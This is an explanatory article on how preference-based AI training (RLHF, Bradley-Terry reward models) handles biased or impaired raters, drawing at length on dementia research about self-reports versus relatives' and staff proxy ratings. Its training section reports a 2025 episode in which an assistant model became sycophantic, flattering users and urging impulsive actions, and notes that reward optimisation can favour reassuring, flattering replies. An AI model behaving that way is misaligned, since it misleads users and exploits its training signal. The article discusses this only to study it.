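# Learning from feedback when raters' judgment is impaired or proxies disagree

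## Raters, proxies and preference-based training

Developers train AI assistants partly by asking people which answers they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts those judgments into a score and trains the assistant to give answers that score well. The method assumes that a person's rating is evidence of what is good for whoever receives the answer. Dementia research has long studied two ways such ratings go wrong. Dementia causes some people to lose awareness of their own difficulties, and the relatives or nurses who answer for them tend to err in a consistent direction.

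A man with moderate dementia who takes several medicines a day asks an assistant whether he can manage them alone. The assistant says he can, and he presses thumbs-up. His daughter later reads the exchange and presses thumbs-down. Which label should developers use to train the assistant?

The evidence on medicines only partly supports the daughter. The scoping review *Medication management information priorities of people living with dementia and their carers* reports that people with dementia commonly manage their own medicines in the early stages, and carers take a larger part as the disease progresses. Moderate dementia falls somewhere in that transition. Another review, *Medicines management issues in dementia and coping strategies*, includes an Australian interview study by While and colleagues (2012) in which people with dementia kept managing their medicines through established routines,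 and family members took on the carer's role as they grew more concerned about safety. A recent trial protocol, *The feasibility of the enhancing medicines self-management for community dwelling people*, starts from the view that self-management could support safe and effective use of medicines. The daughter may have seen missed doses or may simply be worried, and her thumbs-down would look the same in either case.

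### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

A developer begins with a language model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developer therefore collects preference labels, which record that a rater preferred one output to another, or approved of one.

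Raters commonly see a prompt with two responses and mark a preference, often on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in early work on its Claude models but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training on it. Many products also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, which, like a comparison, doesn't record the rater's reasons.

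The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that scores outputs. Developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach a component that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

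P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β states how consistently a rater's choices follow the score difference. The basic version sets β to 1 for everybody. (Papers on direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model, use the same letter for something else: how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.)

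Suppose reply A suggests that the man keep a pill organiser and let his daughter check it on Sundays, while reply B tells him he can manage alone. Let A score 2 and B score 1. With β = 1, the probability that a rater picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. It rises to 0.95 with β = 3 and falls to 0.52, close to chance, with β = 0.1.

Fitting reverses this calculation. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the scores that best explain them differ by about 1. The father and daughter supply one label each way, so the best-fitting difference for that pair is zero. A reward model with no other data would rate the two replies as equally good, although neither the father nor the daughter thinks they are. If a developer assigned one of them a higher β than the other, the scores would move towards that person's choice. The two labels contain no information about whose β should be higher.

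As long as β is positive, the higher-scoring reply is always the more probable choice, so the formula can represent an erratic rater but not a reliably mistaken one. Random errors average out over many labels, but the reward model learns systematic bias, meaning error in a consistent direction, as part of the score. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, objected that most methods of the time assumed people were noisy but unbiased, and listed as an open question how far a system can trust an individual user's responses. Later methods that Liu and colleagues review let β vary with the rater or the type of prompt. This is more realistic for the man in the example, who may judge very well whether a reply is kind but rather badly whether it is safe.

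In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, usually a multiple of a statistical distance between the new model and the old one, discourages the language model from drifting too far, because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of response that raters labelled. Optimisation can lead to other kinds of response that the reward model scores too highly, so a mild tilt towards reassurance in the labels may produce replies more reassuring than any the raters saw.

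Training on user feedback seems to have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to the existing reward signals. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company believed that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It did not isolate the effect of the user ratings, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that they contributed.

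Models are now trained on more than human labels. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert describes how developers use synthetic data, generated at least partly by other AI models, in every stage of training after the initial text prediction. He puts the price of a human preference label at one to ten dollars or more, and that of an AI-generated label at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model critiques and revises its answers against a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two responses.

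People still provide some of the feedback used in training. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic describes training towards the values in a written constitution and reports engaging crowd workers for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's public model summaries (2026), the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. The exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

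Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from these debates that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, and AI-generated data is the reverse. Dementia fits the claim about human data poorly, because people who lose awareness of a deficit can err in the same direction every time.

### Dementia, self-report and proxies

In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) give the diagnostic definition of dementia as a significant decline from a person's earlier level in at least one area of cognition, such as memory, language or attention. The decline must persist, get worse over time and reduce the person's ability to carry out everyday activities. "Moderate" dementia commonly means a score of 10 to 20 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test.

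In anosognosia, or impaired insight, an illness reduces a person's awareness of their own deficits. Insight, memory and judgment typically decline as dementia progresses. But research suggests that in the mild and moderate stages people can still give dependable ratings of their quality of life, so the man's diagnosis alone does not invalidate his label.

A self-report is a person's rating of their own state, experience or preference. A proxy is a person, such as a relative, nurse or clinician, who rates on someone else's behalf. Researchers can ask the proxy to answer as they think the person would (the proxy-patient perspective) or to give their own view of the person's state (the proxy-proxy perspective). The inter-rater gap is the difference between a self-report and a proxy's rating of the same person. In dementia, the proxy's rating is generally lower.

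The daughter could honestly give opposite answers to "Would your father like this reply?" and "Is this reply good for him?" If she clicks thumbs-down, the rating doesn't show which question she was answering.

Most of the research relies on a few quality-of-life questionnaires:

- The QOL-AD (Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease) has 13 items, including mood, energy, memory, family and money. Respondents rate each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), as *Quality of Life in Patients with Dementia with Lewy Bodies* sets out. Relatives who fill in the family version rate the person's situation as they themselves see it.
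- The DEMQOL has 28 questions with four possible answers, from "a lot" to "not at all". Some concern feelings, and most of the rest concern how worried the person has been about something, according to *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*. The proxy version has 31 questions, and *An empirical comparison of the measurement properties* confirms that proxies give the answers they think the person would give.
- The EQ-5D is a general health measure with no special connection to dementia. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures* explains how researchers convert the answers into a single index, using values that the general population places on different states of health. It has a proxy version for each perspective.

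The wording of these items can affect whether an answer is accurate. A man who is unaware of his memory loss may wrongly rate his memory "good" on the QOL-AD, but he may be accurate in answering "not at all" to the DEMQOL question about how worried he has been about his memory.

### Three questions in one label

The medication case mixes a question about experience, a question about ability and a question about authority.

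The man's own report is the strongest evidence of what he experiences. The World Health Organization defines quality of life as people's perceptions of their position in life, and Engel and colleagues call self-report the gold standard. His daughter can only infer whether the reply reassured him, while he experiences it directly.

Neither thumb rating shows whether he can in fact manage his medicines. *Standardised assessment of patients' capacity to manage medications*, a review of published tests, notes that some older people overestimate their competence because they have difficulty judging it or are reluctant to admit that they cannot cope. Informants' reports are also subjective and open to bias. Health professionals are not good at predicting this kind of everyday ability, and scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination correlate with it inconsistently. The sensible course is to give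 him a standardised test in which he shows what he can do with the medicines.

In law and medicine, decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It is separate from the skill the decision concerns, so a man who can't sort his tablets may still be able to decide who sorts them. No rating of the assistant's reply, whether from him or his daughter, can establish who should decide.

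His thumbs-up could therefore mean "that made me feel better", "that is correct" or "leave this to me", and a reward model receives the same label in each case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the same problem among ordinary raters. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so their disagreement is partly about what the word means. Consistency checks will not reveal this, since someone who always reads "helpful" in the same unintended way gives stable answers. They propose fixing the rating instrument, which in the medication case would mean asking about comfort separately and judging the reply's accuracy by a test of the man's ability. There is no good answer to which of the two original labels to train on, because each stands for too many things.

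### Limits of the analogy

Findings about quality-of-life scores do not automatically apply to comparisons of two AI outputs. Suppose the daughter always rates her father's life five points lower than he does. This would distort a clinical trial that relied on her ratings. A similar constant bias would not affect a comparison of two replies, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so the bias cancels. An error biases the comparison only if it depends on something that differs between the replies, such as how reassuring they are, and the questionnaires do not measure errors of that sort. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply is more like a questionnaire item, since a habitually gloomy rater would press thumbs-down more often.

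The raters also differ, since most people who label AI outputs do not have dementia. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. These workers often judge replies on behalf of users they have never met, which arguably puts them closer to the daughter's position than to her father's, although they lack her knowledge of the person. Lambert raises an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies, given the risk of rewarding flattery. This resembles the choice between self-report and proxy report, but the comparison is an analogy rather than a finding from dementia care.

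Healthy raters also give unreliable labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The people they studied may have had no settled preference to report, which is different from being confidently wrong about oneself. Dementia research is most informative about this second problem, partly because clinicians can often test the ability in question directly and compare the result with what the person and the proxy believe.

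## How proxy ratings differ from self-ratings in dementia, and why

We can't tell from a single thumbs-down whether the daughter is too pessimistic or well informed. Studies of many pairs of people with dementia and their proxies can show how relatives and nurses usually rate them, and what those ratings depend on. The average gap between proxy ratings and self-ratings depends on the question the proxies answer, and individual pairs differ far more than the average suggests.

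What can be done about a gap between proxy ratings and self-ratings depends on its cause. If every proxy rated five points too low, a researcher could add five points to each proxy rating. A fixed correction would not work if the gap grew with the carer's exhaustion. A gap also does not show that the proxy is wrong, because the proxy and the person with dementia may have understood the question differently.

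### The average gap

In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,330 pairs of self- and proxy ratings from RightTimePlaceCare, a study of dementia care in eight European countries. People with dementia rated their own quality of life at 33.2 on average on the QOL-AD, which runs from 13 to 52. Their proxies, who were asked for their own view of the person's quality of life (the proxy-proxy perspective), gave an average rating of 29.8.

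That 3.4-point difference is not directly comparable with a difference on the EQ-5D, whose index generally lies between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The self-ratings had a standard deviation of 6.1 and the proxy ratings 5.5, which pool to about 5.8. Dividing 3.4 by 5.8 gives a standardised mean difference of about 0.59, meaning the average self-rating was a little over half a standard deviation above the average proxy rating.

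Engel and colleagues pooled differences between proxy ratings and self-ratings from 96 studies, with 635 observations in total. The standardised gap was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.61) under the proxy-proxy perspective and 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) under the proxy-patient perspective. It was 0.59 where studies did not make the perspective clear.

These averages are less reliable than a total of 635 observations might suggest. Each observation is a pair of mean scores, and one study could contribute dozens by reporting subgroups, repeat visits or single questionnaire items. Engel and colleagues describe no adjustment for observations from the same study, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The results also varied greatly between studies, and chance accounts for very little of that variation. There were 501 observations for the proxy-proxy perspective but only 62 for the proxy-patient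 perspective.

A fairer comparison is to ask the same carers both questions. Bosboom, Alfonso and colleagues (2012) did this in *Quality of life in Alzheimer's disease*, with 80 people who had mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease and each person's family carer. On the QOL-AD, the people with Alzheimer's rated themselves 34.7 on average. Their carers averaged 32.1 when they answered as they thought the person would, and 29.5 when they gave their own view. Asking carers to answer as the person would therefore halved the gap between carer ratings and self-ratings, from 5.2 points to 2.6. Engel and colleagues found only one other study with this design, by Leontjevas and colleagues (2016). Its EQ-5D scores fall in the same order, with 0.609 for the self-report, 0.555 for the carer's guess at the person's answer and 0.492 for the carer's own view.

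Two results in the meta-analysis don't fit this pattern. Across studies, the QOL-AD gap was 4.18 points under the proxy-proxy perspective and slightly larger, at 4.30 points, under the proxy-patient perspective. But the 4.30 figure comes from four observations in three studies, compared with 130 observations for the 4.18 figure, and the two groups of studies recruited different people. Bosboom and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about how the perspective proxies are asked to take affects the gap.

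On the DEMQOL, the proxies' average total was higher than the self-report average, 94.3 against 92.2, but the two totals are on different scales. The 28-item self-report runs from 28 to 112 and the 31-item proxy version from 31 to 124 (Farina, King and colleagues, 2020, *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life*). The average answer per item was 3.29 for the people with dementia and 3.04 for the proxies, so by this measure the proxies' ratings were lower, as usual. This correction is only rough, because the two versions don't contain the same questions, and a proper conversion needs a crosswalk between them.

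The problem may also affect the headline result, because 18 of the 62 proxy-patient observations compare these unequal totals. Rescaling the proxies' average to 28 items lowers it to about 85, which leaves a gap of 7 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. If the standardised analysis used the uncorrected totals, as the comparison of raw scores did, correcting them would raise the pooled figure from 0.25 to roughly 0.45, much closer to the proxy-proxy figure of 0.53. The perspective seems to matter, because the same carers gave different answers to the two questions, but how much it matters is far less certain.

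### Agreement about individuals

An average gap, even an accurate one, doesn't show whether proxies are right about particular people. Suppose four people rate themselves on the QOL-AD and two groups of proxies rate them as well:

| Person | Self-report | Scattered proxies | Consistently low proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 36 | 23 |
| B | 32 | 40 | 27 |
| C | 36 | 28 | 31 |
| D | 40 | 32 | 35 |
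| Average | 34 | 34 | 29 |

The scattered proxies rate each person eight points above or below the self-report, but these errors cancel out, so their average gap is zero. The consistently low proxies rate every person five points below the self-report, so adding five to each of their ratings recovers every self-report. Someone who compared only the average gaps would choose the scattered proxies, even though the consistently low proxies are the better choice.

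The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) separates these cases. It estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated rather than from disagreement between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually describe anything below 0.5 as poor. The version that counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement is 0.68 for the consistently low proxies and below zero, meaning no agreement, for the scattered ones.

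Engel and colleagues found 17 usable ICCs in six studies, with a pooled value of 0.30. The pooled ICC was slightly higher for the proxy-patient perspective (0.36) than for the proxy-proxy perspective (0.26), but the confidence intervals overlapped. The original studies often didn't report which version of the ICC they had used, and some versions ignore a constant gap between raters.

An ICC also depends on how varied the sample is. If everyone in a study has a similar quality of life, even small disagreements will make the ICC low. Bland-Altman limits avoid this problem because they measure disagreement in points on the questionnaire. To calculate them, the researcher subtracts one rating from the other for each pair, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations from the mean difference. About 95% of the differences should fall between the two limits. For the scattered proxies in the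 table, the limits are roughly 18 points below and 18 points above the self-report. For the consistently low proxies, both limits are exactly five points below it.

Römhild and colleagues decided in advance to accept proxy scores within three points of the self-report. The limits they found ran from 15.7 points below the self-report to 8.5 points above it. If a proxy gives a score of 30, the person's own score could plausibly be anything from about 22 to 46, which covers most of the scale.

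Römhild and colleagues point out that the method sets these limits wide enough to enclose about 95% of pairs, however bad the agreement. Agreement is therefore better judged by how narrow the limits are. Bosboom and colleagues concluded that their patients and carers agreed within an acceptable range, partly because no more than 5% of pairs fell outside the limits, but those limits were far wider than three points.

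The individual items of the QOL-AD show the same thing. Römhild and colleagues measured agreement on each item with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. People with dementia and their proxies both averaged 2.5 out of 4 on the question about money, but kappa was only 0.10, and it was 0.02 for "life as a whole". Kappa was highest for marriage, at 0.26, and below 0.20 for every other item. Knowing that proxies rate a few points low on average would therefore not help much in guessing what the father in the medication example thinks of his own life.

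### Severity of dementia

The gap seems to widen as dementia progresses. Engel and colleagues found the following standardised gaps, with the number of observations in brackets. A negative number means the proxies gave the higher rating.

| Severity | Proxy-proxy perspective | Proxy-patient perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.39 (26) | −0.09 (3) |
| Moderate | 0.74 (24) | −0.13 (2) |
| Severe | 1.28 (4) | 0.53 (1) |

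The rise from mild to moderate dementia under the proxy-proxy perspective has reasonable support. The figures for severe dementia have very little, since they come from five observations, plus two from studies where the perspective was unclear. People with severe dementia who can still complete a questionnaire are also unlikely to be typical of the group. Engel and colleagues suggest that the negative gaps may arise because people in the early stages are painfully aware of their growing difficulties and judge their lives more harshly than proxies expect. The unequal DEMQOL totals could also produce negative gaps.

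A widening gap could mean that self-ratings rise, that proxy ratings fall, or both. The MODEM study, a British project on dementia care, was well suited to finding out because its researchers recruited similar numbers of people with mild, moderate and severe cognitive impairment. Farina and colleagues analysed its 307 pairs. Self-ratings barely differed between the mild and moderate groups (90.5 and 92.8 on the DEMQOL, and 0.8 for both on the EQ-5D). The researchers did not collect self-ratings from the severe group. Proxies' average EQ-5D ratings fell from 0.7 in the mild group to 0.5 in the moderate and 0.4 in the severe.

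Farina and colleagues then allowed for age, gender, living in a care home, behavioural symptoms and the carer's health. The person's cognitive score explained a further 4% of the variation in the proxies' EQ-5D ratings and 6% of the variation in DEMQOL-Proxy ratings. It explained no more than 2% of the variation in any self-rating, and none of those relationships was statistically significant.

The proxies' EQ-5D ratings fell as severity increased, but their average DEMQOL-Proxy score rose from 93.5 in the mild group to 98.1 in the severe group. This is probably because the EQ-5D focuses on abilities and the DEMQOL-Proxy on feelings and worries. A man may lose the ability to dress himself and also worry less about his memory. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.16, even though the same carers were rating the same people. Proxies therefore don't necessarily rate life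 as worse when dementia is more severe, at least when they answer questions about worry.

Schiffczyk, Romero and colleagues (2010), in *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, found a similar split in 137 pairs, nearly all married couples living together. Proxies gave worse EQ-5D ratings when dementia was more severe, but self-ratings did not change significantly. Even among people with mild dementia, the gap was wider for those with lower cognitive scores. The researchers concluded that the EQ-5D is useless in dementia research because people can lose obvious abilities without rating their lives any lower.

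That conclusion assumes that quality of life should fall as abilities do. Farina and colleagues think it may not, since people adapt to gradual losses, and people with other serious disabilities often report good lives too (the "disability paradox"). Impaired insight could also keep self-ratings high. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether a person has adapted to their losses or hasn't noticed them.

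There is some evidence that the visible consequences of dementia matter more to the gap between proxy ratings and self-ratings than the cognitive score does. Römhild and colleagues found no significant relationship between the cognitive score and the gap once they had allowed for behavioural symptoms, everyday functioning and setting. Greater dependence on others and behavioural symptoms such as agitation both widened the gap. However, their sample probably under-represents severe dementia, because about a third of the original 2,014 pairs lacked a total score from one or both raters.

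### The carer's own life

Self-ratings and proxy ratings also depend on different things. *Quality of Life in Alzheimer's disease* found that self-ratings were associated with depression, insight and anti-dementia medication, while carers' ratings were associated with the person's cognitive function and depression. A review of 19 studies, *Quality of Life Assessment in Older Adults with Dementia* (2021), lists taking many medicines among the common influences on self-ratings, and caregiver burden among those on proxy ratings.

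Because burden is a characteristic of the carer, its appearance on that list raises the possibility that carers project their own state onto the person they are rating. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, looked for this in 175 pairs of carers and people with dementia, which was mild in most cases. Interviewers questioned the two members of each pair separately, at the start of the study and again after six and twelve months. Carers rated both their own health and the person's, from their own point of view, on a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 100 (the best).

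Carers who rated themselves higher also tended to rate the person they cared for higher. The correlation was 0.25 at the start, 0.43 at six months and 0.20 at twelve months. When Arons and colleagues repeated the analysis with the EQ-5D index, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.13 and none was statistically significant. Perhaps carers' own feelings affect their answers to specific questions about walking or washing less than they affect a single overall rating.

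Arons and colleagues then tried to predict the overall mark from the carer's age, sex and answers to the 13 QOL-AD items about their own life. Three of these had statistically significant coefficients:

- For each step up the four-point item on "life as a whole", carers rated the person 5.78 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 9.71).
- For each step up the item on money, they rated the person 5.53 points lower.
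- For each extra year of the carer's age, the rating was 0.19 points higher, or about four points over twenty years.

The "life as a whole" result looks like projection, but the money result doesn't, because carers who were comfortable with their finances and simply projecting would think the person was better off too. Arons and colleagues suggest that wealthier carers may feel the contrast between their own life and the person's more sharply, but did not test this. The carer's own mood, perhaps the most natural thing to project, had a coefficient close to zero. With 15 predictors in the model, one or two may also look significant by chance, and none of these three results would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

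The larger weakness is that the model contains no information about the person with dementia. Suppose the father falls and breaks his hip. His life gets worse, and so does his daughter's, because she gives up her weekends to look after him. If she then gives low ratings to both their lives, both ratings may be accurate. Across many families, this would produce the correlation that Arons and colleagues found, without any projection. They also found that carer characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation, and infer that the person's actual condition matters much more. But a model that leaves out that condition can't show this, and some of the remaining variation will be noise.

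Separating projection from shared circumstances requires holding the person's condition constant. Farina and colleagues come closer to this by adjusting for cognition, behavioural symptoms, age, gender and place of residence. After these adjustments, carers in better health still gave higher DEMQOL-Proxy ratings. The difference between the bottom and top of the carer's EQ-5D index corresponded to about 8 points (2.1 to 14.1) on a scale that spans 93 points. If shared hardship explained this, the carer's health should also predict how people with dementia rate themselves, but it did not significantly predict any of the three self-report measures.

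This only modestly favours projection. The estimate for the DEMQOL self-report was 3.5 points (interval −3.8 to 10.8), which overlaps heavily with the estimate for the proxies, and it came from a smaller group that excluded people with severe dementia. The carer's health also did not significantly predict the proxies' EQ-5D ratings. The DEMQOL-Proxy asks carers for the person's likely answer, so its result suggests that asking carers to take the person's perspective may not keep their own health from affecting the rating.

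It is also hard to tell whether proxies' low mood and burden distort their ratings or result from the person's condition. Schiffczyk and colleagues found that more depressed proxies rated the person's quality of life worse, with a correlation of 0.32, but living with someone who is doing badly can itself be depressing. Proxies with better verbal fluency also gave worse ratings, which low mood does not obviously explain. Burden can have a strong correlation with ratings. *Relationship between caregiver characteristics and the reported quality of life* reports −0.64 for carers' ratings of people with mild and moderate dementia. Some of that must reflect the fact that people who are more ill are harder to care for.

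Römhild and colleagues provide a better estimate, because they adjusted for the person's behaviour, cognition, depression and everyday functioning. Among pairs living at home, each extra point on a 0-to-88 burden scale widened the gap by 0.10 QOL-AD points, so a 30-point difference in burden would change the gap by only three points. Greater distress about the person's symptoms, a second measure, went with a smaller gap, which Römhild and colleagues attribute to its overlap with the burden scale. Their full model explained only 8% of the variation in the gap. Burden does seem to lower carers' ratings, but correcting for it would leave most of the disagreement.

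### Standards of comparison and hidden feelings

Some of the disagreement between ratings may come from different standards of comparison rather than bias. Qualitative research that Engel and colleagues cite suggests that people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with how they used to be. Even when a father and daughter agree on every fact about his day, he may think he is doing rather well for a man of 82, while she remembers him running a business and may think he is doing badly.

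People with dementia may also revise their standards as they live with the illness, which researchers call response shift. A walk to the shop that was once a chore might now be the best part of a good day. If a daughter still rates her father's life by his old standards, her lower rating is accurate by those standards but doesn't reflect the ones he uses now.

Ng, Doherty and colleagues (2026) observed carers making such comparisons in *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*. They asked 19 Australian carers to think aloud while completing a short health and wellbeing questionnaire on behalf of someone with dementia. The questions concerned the past seven days, but every carer used earlier behaviour to interpret what they had seen that week. One said she would have chosen "slight difficulties" six months before but was now choosing "some difficulties". Others drew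 on the person's character before the illness. One carer took a man's singing as a sign of anxiety because he had always broken into song when he was anxious.

The same interviews suggest that carers don't fully separate the two proxy perspectives. All 19 carers relied on their own observations and opinions. Nearly half also imagined what the person would say, but none relied on that alone, and some overruled what the person had actually said. One woman had said she could go on holiday and look after herself, but her carer did not believe her. A rating labelled "proxy-proxy" can therefore contain some of the person's viewpoint, and one labelled "proxy-patient" probably contains some of the carer's. The interviews don't show that carers ignore a request for the person's likely answer, because the questionnaire's instructions didn't make one.

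Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, asked carers whether their own viewpoint or that of the person they cared for was more useful when talking to health professionals. For pain in dementia, 11 of 29 chose the person's viewpoint, and for physical function, 13 of 33 said either would do. Carers valued the person's viewpoint for its empathy, and their own for being objective and avoiding conflict. The groups were small and were recruited through an online course.

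A carer who sincerely tries to report the person's feelings still has to infer them. Carers in Ng and colleagues' study judged loneliness partly by how much company the person had had, although one pointed out that someone can sit chatting and still feel lonely. To judge whether the person felt in control of daily life, they considered how much the person resisted help, but people may also resist help because they are in pain or embarrassed.

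Researchers generally expect proxies to do better on things they can see. Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues (2022), in *Convergent validity of EQ-5D with core outcomes in dementia*, class mobility, self-care and usual activities as more observable than pain and anxiety. Data from Arons and colleagues fit this expectation. Agreement between people with dementia and their carers was about 0.5 on the EQ-5D index, which mostly concerns visible activities, but between 0.18 and 0.42 on the single overall rating.

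Other results suggest that proxies don't always report accurately even what they can see. In RightTimePlaceCare, agreement was equally poor on physical health and mood, with a kappa of 0.11 for each. According to *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations*, relatives' and friends' reports about mobility often contradicted measures of how well the person functioned, although staff did better.

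Hussain and colleagues found across 30 studies that proxy EQ-5D ratings generally follow clinical measures of function and behaviour more closely than self-ratings do. This is some evidence that proxies are better judges of what the person can do, but it is weakened because carers often complete the clinical measures too. In Schiffczyk and colleagues' study, for instance, the same proxies rated the person's quality of life, behaviour and everyday abilities, so some consistency between these ratings was to be expected. The closer match also doesn't directly show whether proxies know how the person feels.

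### Relatives and staff

Nursing-home staff may be less affected than relatives by exhaustion or grief for the person's past self, but in RightTimePlaceCare their ratings were no more reliable for individuals. On average, staff rated residents only one point lower than the residents rated themselves, while relatives of people living at home rated them 4.7 points lower. But like the scattered proxies in the table, staff disagreed widely with individual residents. Their Bland-Altman limits ran from 13.4 points below the self-report to 11.4 above, a range of about 25 points, compared with about 23 for the relatives.

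The comparison also mixes up the rater with the setting, since staff rated only people in nursing homes and relatives rated only people at home. A better comparison has both rate the same residents. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found four studies that did so, with 1,290 participants. The standardised difference between staff and relatives was close to zero, at 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.19). So the contrast in RightTimePlaceCare may reflect where people live more than who rates them. Relatives of care-home residents no longer provide most of the daily care, which could itself bring their ratings closer to those of staff.

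The meta-analysis is consistent with at most a small difference between family and professional carers. Under the proxy-proxy perspective, Engel and colleagues found a gap between proxy ratings and self-ratings of 0.56 for family carers and 0.45 for professional ones, with overlapping intervals. Under the proxy-patient perspective, the gaps were 0.228 and 0.232. That difference of 0.004 is no evidence for Engel and colleagues' suggestion that relatives may be better at imagining the person's answer.

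Staff and relatives can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about particular residents. Of the three studies in Robertson and colleagues' review that tested this agreement, two found a significant correlation between staff and relatives' ratings, and the third found poor agreement, with an ICC below 0.4. The two groups see different parts of a resident's life. Staff gave lower ratings to residents whose behaviour was challenging, but relatives did not, possibly because such behaviour is more common during washing and dressing, when relatives are rarely present. Relatives gave lower ratings when they saw more use of physical restraint and when the family contributed to the fees.

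Staff with more burnout or work stress also rated residents lower. One study in the review, by Beer and colleagues (2010), allows a rough test of whether staff were projecting their own distress onto residents, because relatives rated the same residents. When staff distress was higher, staff ratings were 10.5 points lower and relatives' ratings were 4.6 points lower. The relatives did not share the staff's distress, so their lower ratings suggest that some of those residents really were worse off. The additional drop of about six points in staff ratings could be projection, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly and staff may also have seen problems that relatives missed.

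## What impaired insight does to a self-rating

A daughter's exhaustion can partly explain why she rates her father's life lower than he does. Researchers often attribute the rest of the gap to impaired insight, meaning that he rates his life highly because he doesn't notice what he has lost. Testing that explanation requires a measure of insight that doesn't depend on the daughter's opinion, but half the content of one of the most widely used measures comes from her.

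Memory loss could plausibly explain why impaired insight would produce errors in one direction. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021), a review of 283 articles, describes a model in which the brain compares feedback from a recent action with a stored picture of the person's abilities, and updates the picture if they disagree. Alzheimer's disease mainly damages recent memories and spares older ones. A man may realise that he has just missed a tablet but then forget that he did, so his picture of himself still dates from before the illness. Researchers call this the "petrified self". The review finds partial support for it, since patients often recognise a poor performance shortly afterwards but don't carry that knowledge into their long-term view of themselves.

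Cacciamani and colleagues report that estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's dementia have anosognosia range from 40% to 91%, depending on the severity of the dementia and the method of measurement. DeNPRU Exeter's *Managing care challenges related to lack of awareness* (2025) notes that some people show more awareness as they adjust to the diagnosis.

### Three ways of measuring insight

A clinician can interview the patient and the carer separately and judge how much the patient understands. Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used a scale based on such interviews. It covers four topics: the reason for the visit, cognitive deficits, problems with everyday functioning, and the progression of the condition. The examiner scores each topic 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight or 2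 for none, and a total of 2 or more counts as anosognosia.

Another method compares the patient's answers with the carer's. The Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia (AQ-D) has 30 questions about memory, everyday tasks, interests and mood. Patient and carer answer separately, rating each difficulty from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"), so each total can range from 0 to 90. The insight score is the carer's total minus the patient's, and a high score means poor awareness. Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024) report in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* that earlier studies classed patients who scored up to 14 as aware, 15 to 31 as borderline and above 32 as unaware. Their own study classed everyone who scored 14 or more as unaware.

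The remaining method needs no carer and compares people's estimates of their own performance with their test results. If a man expects to recall eight words out of ten and recalls three, he has overestimated himself by 50% of the maximum score. But people may find it hard to judge themselves on unfamiliar tasks, and the gap between estimate and result can be misleading. Someone who calls every performance "average" will look overconfident on the tests he does badly and too modest on the ones he does well, even if he never judged any of them.

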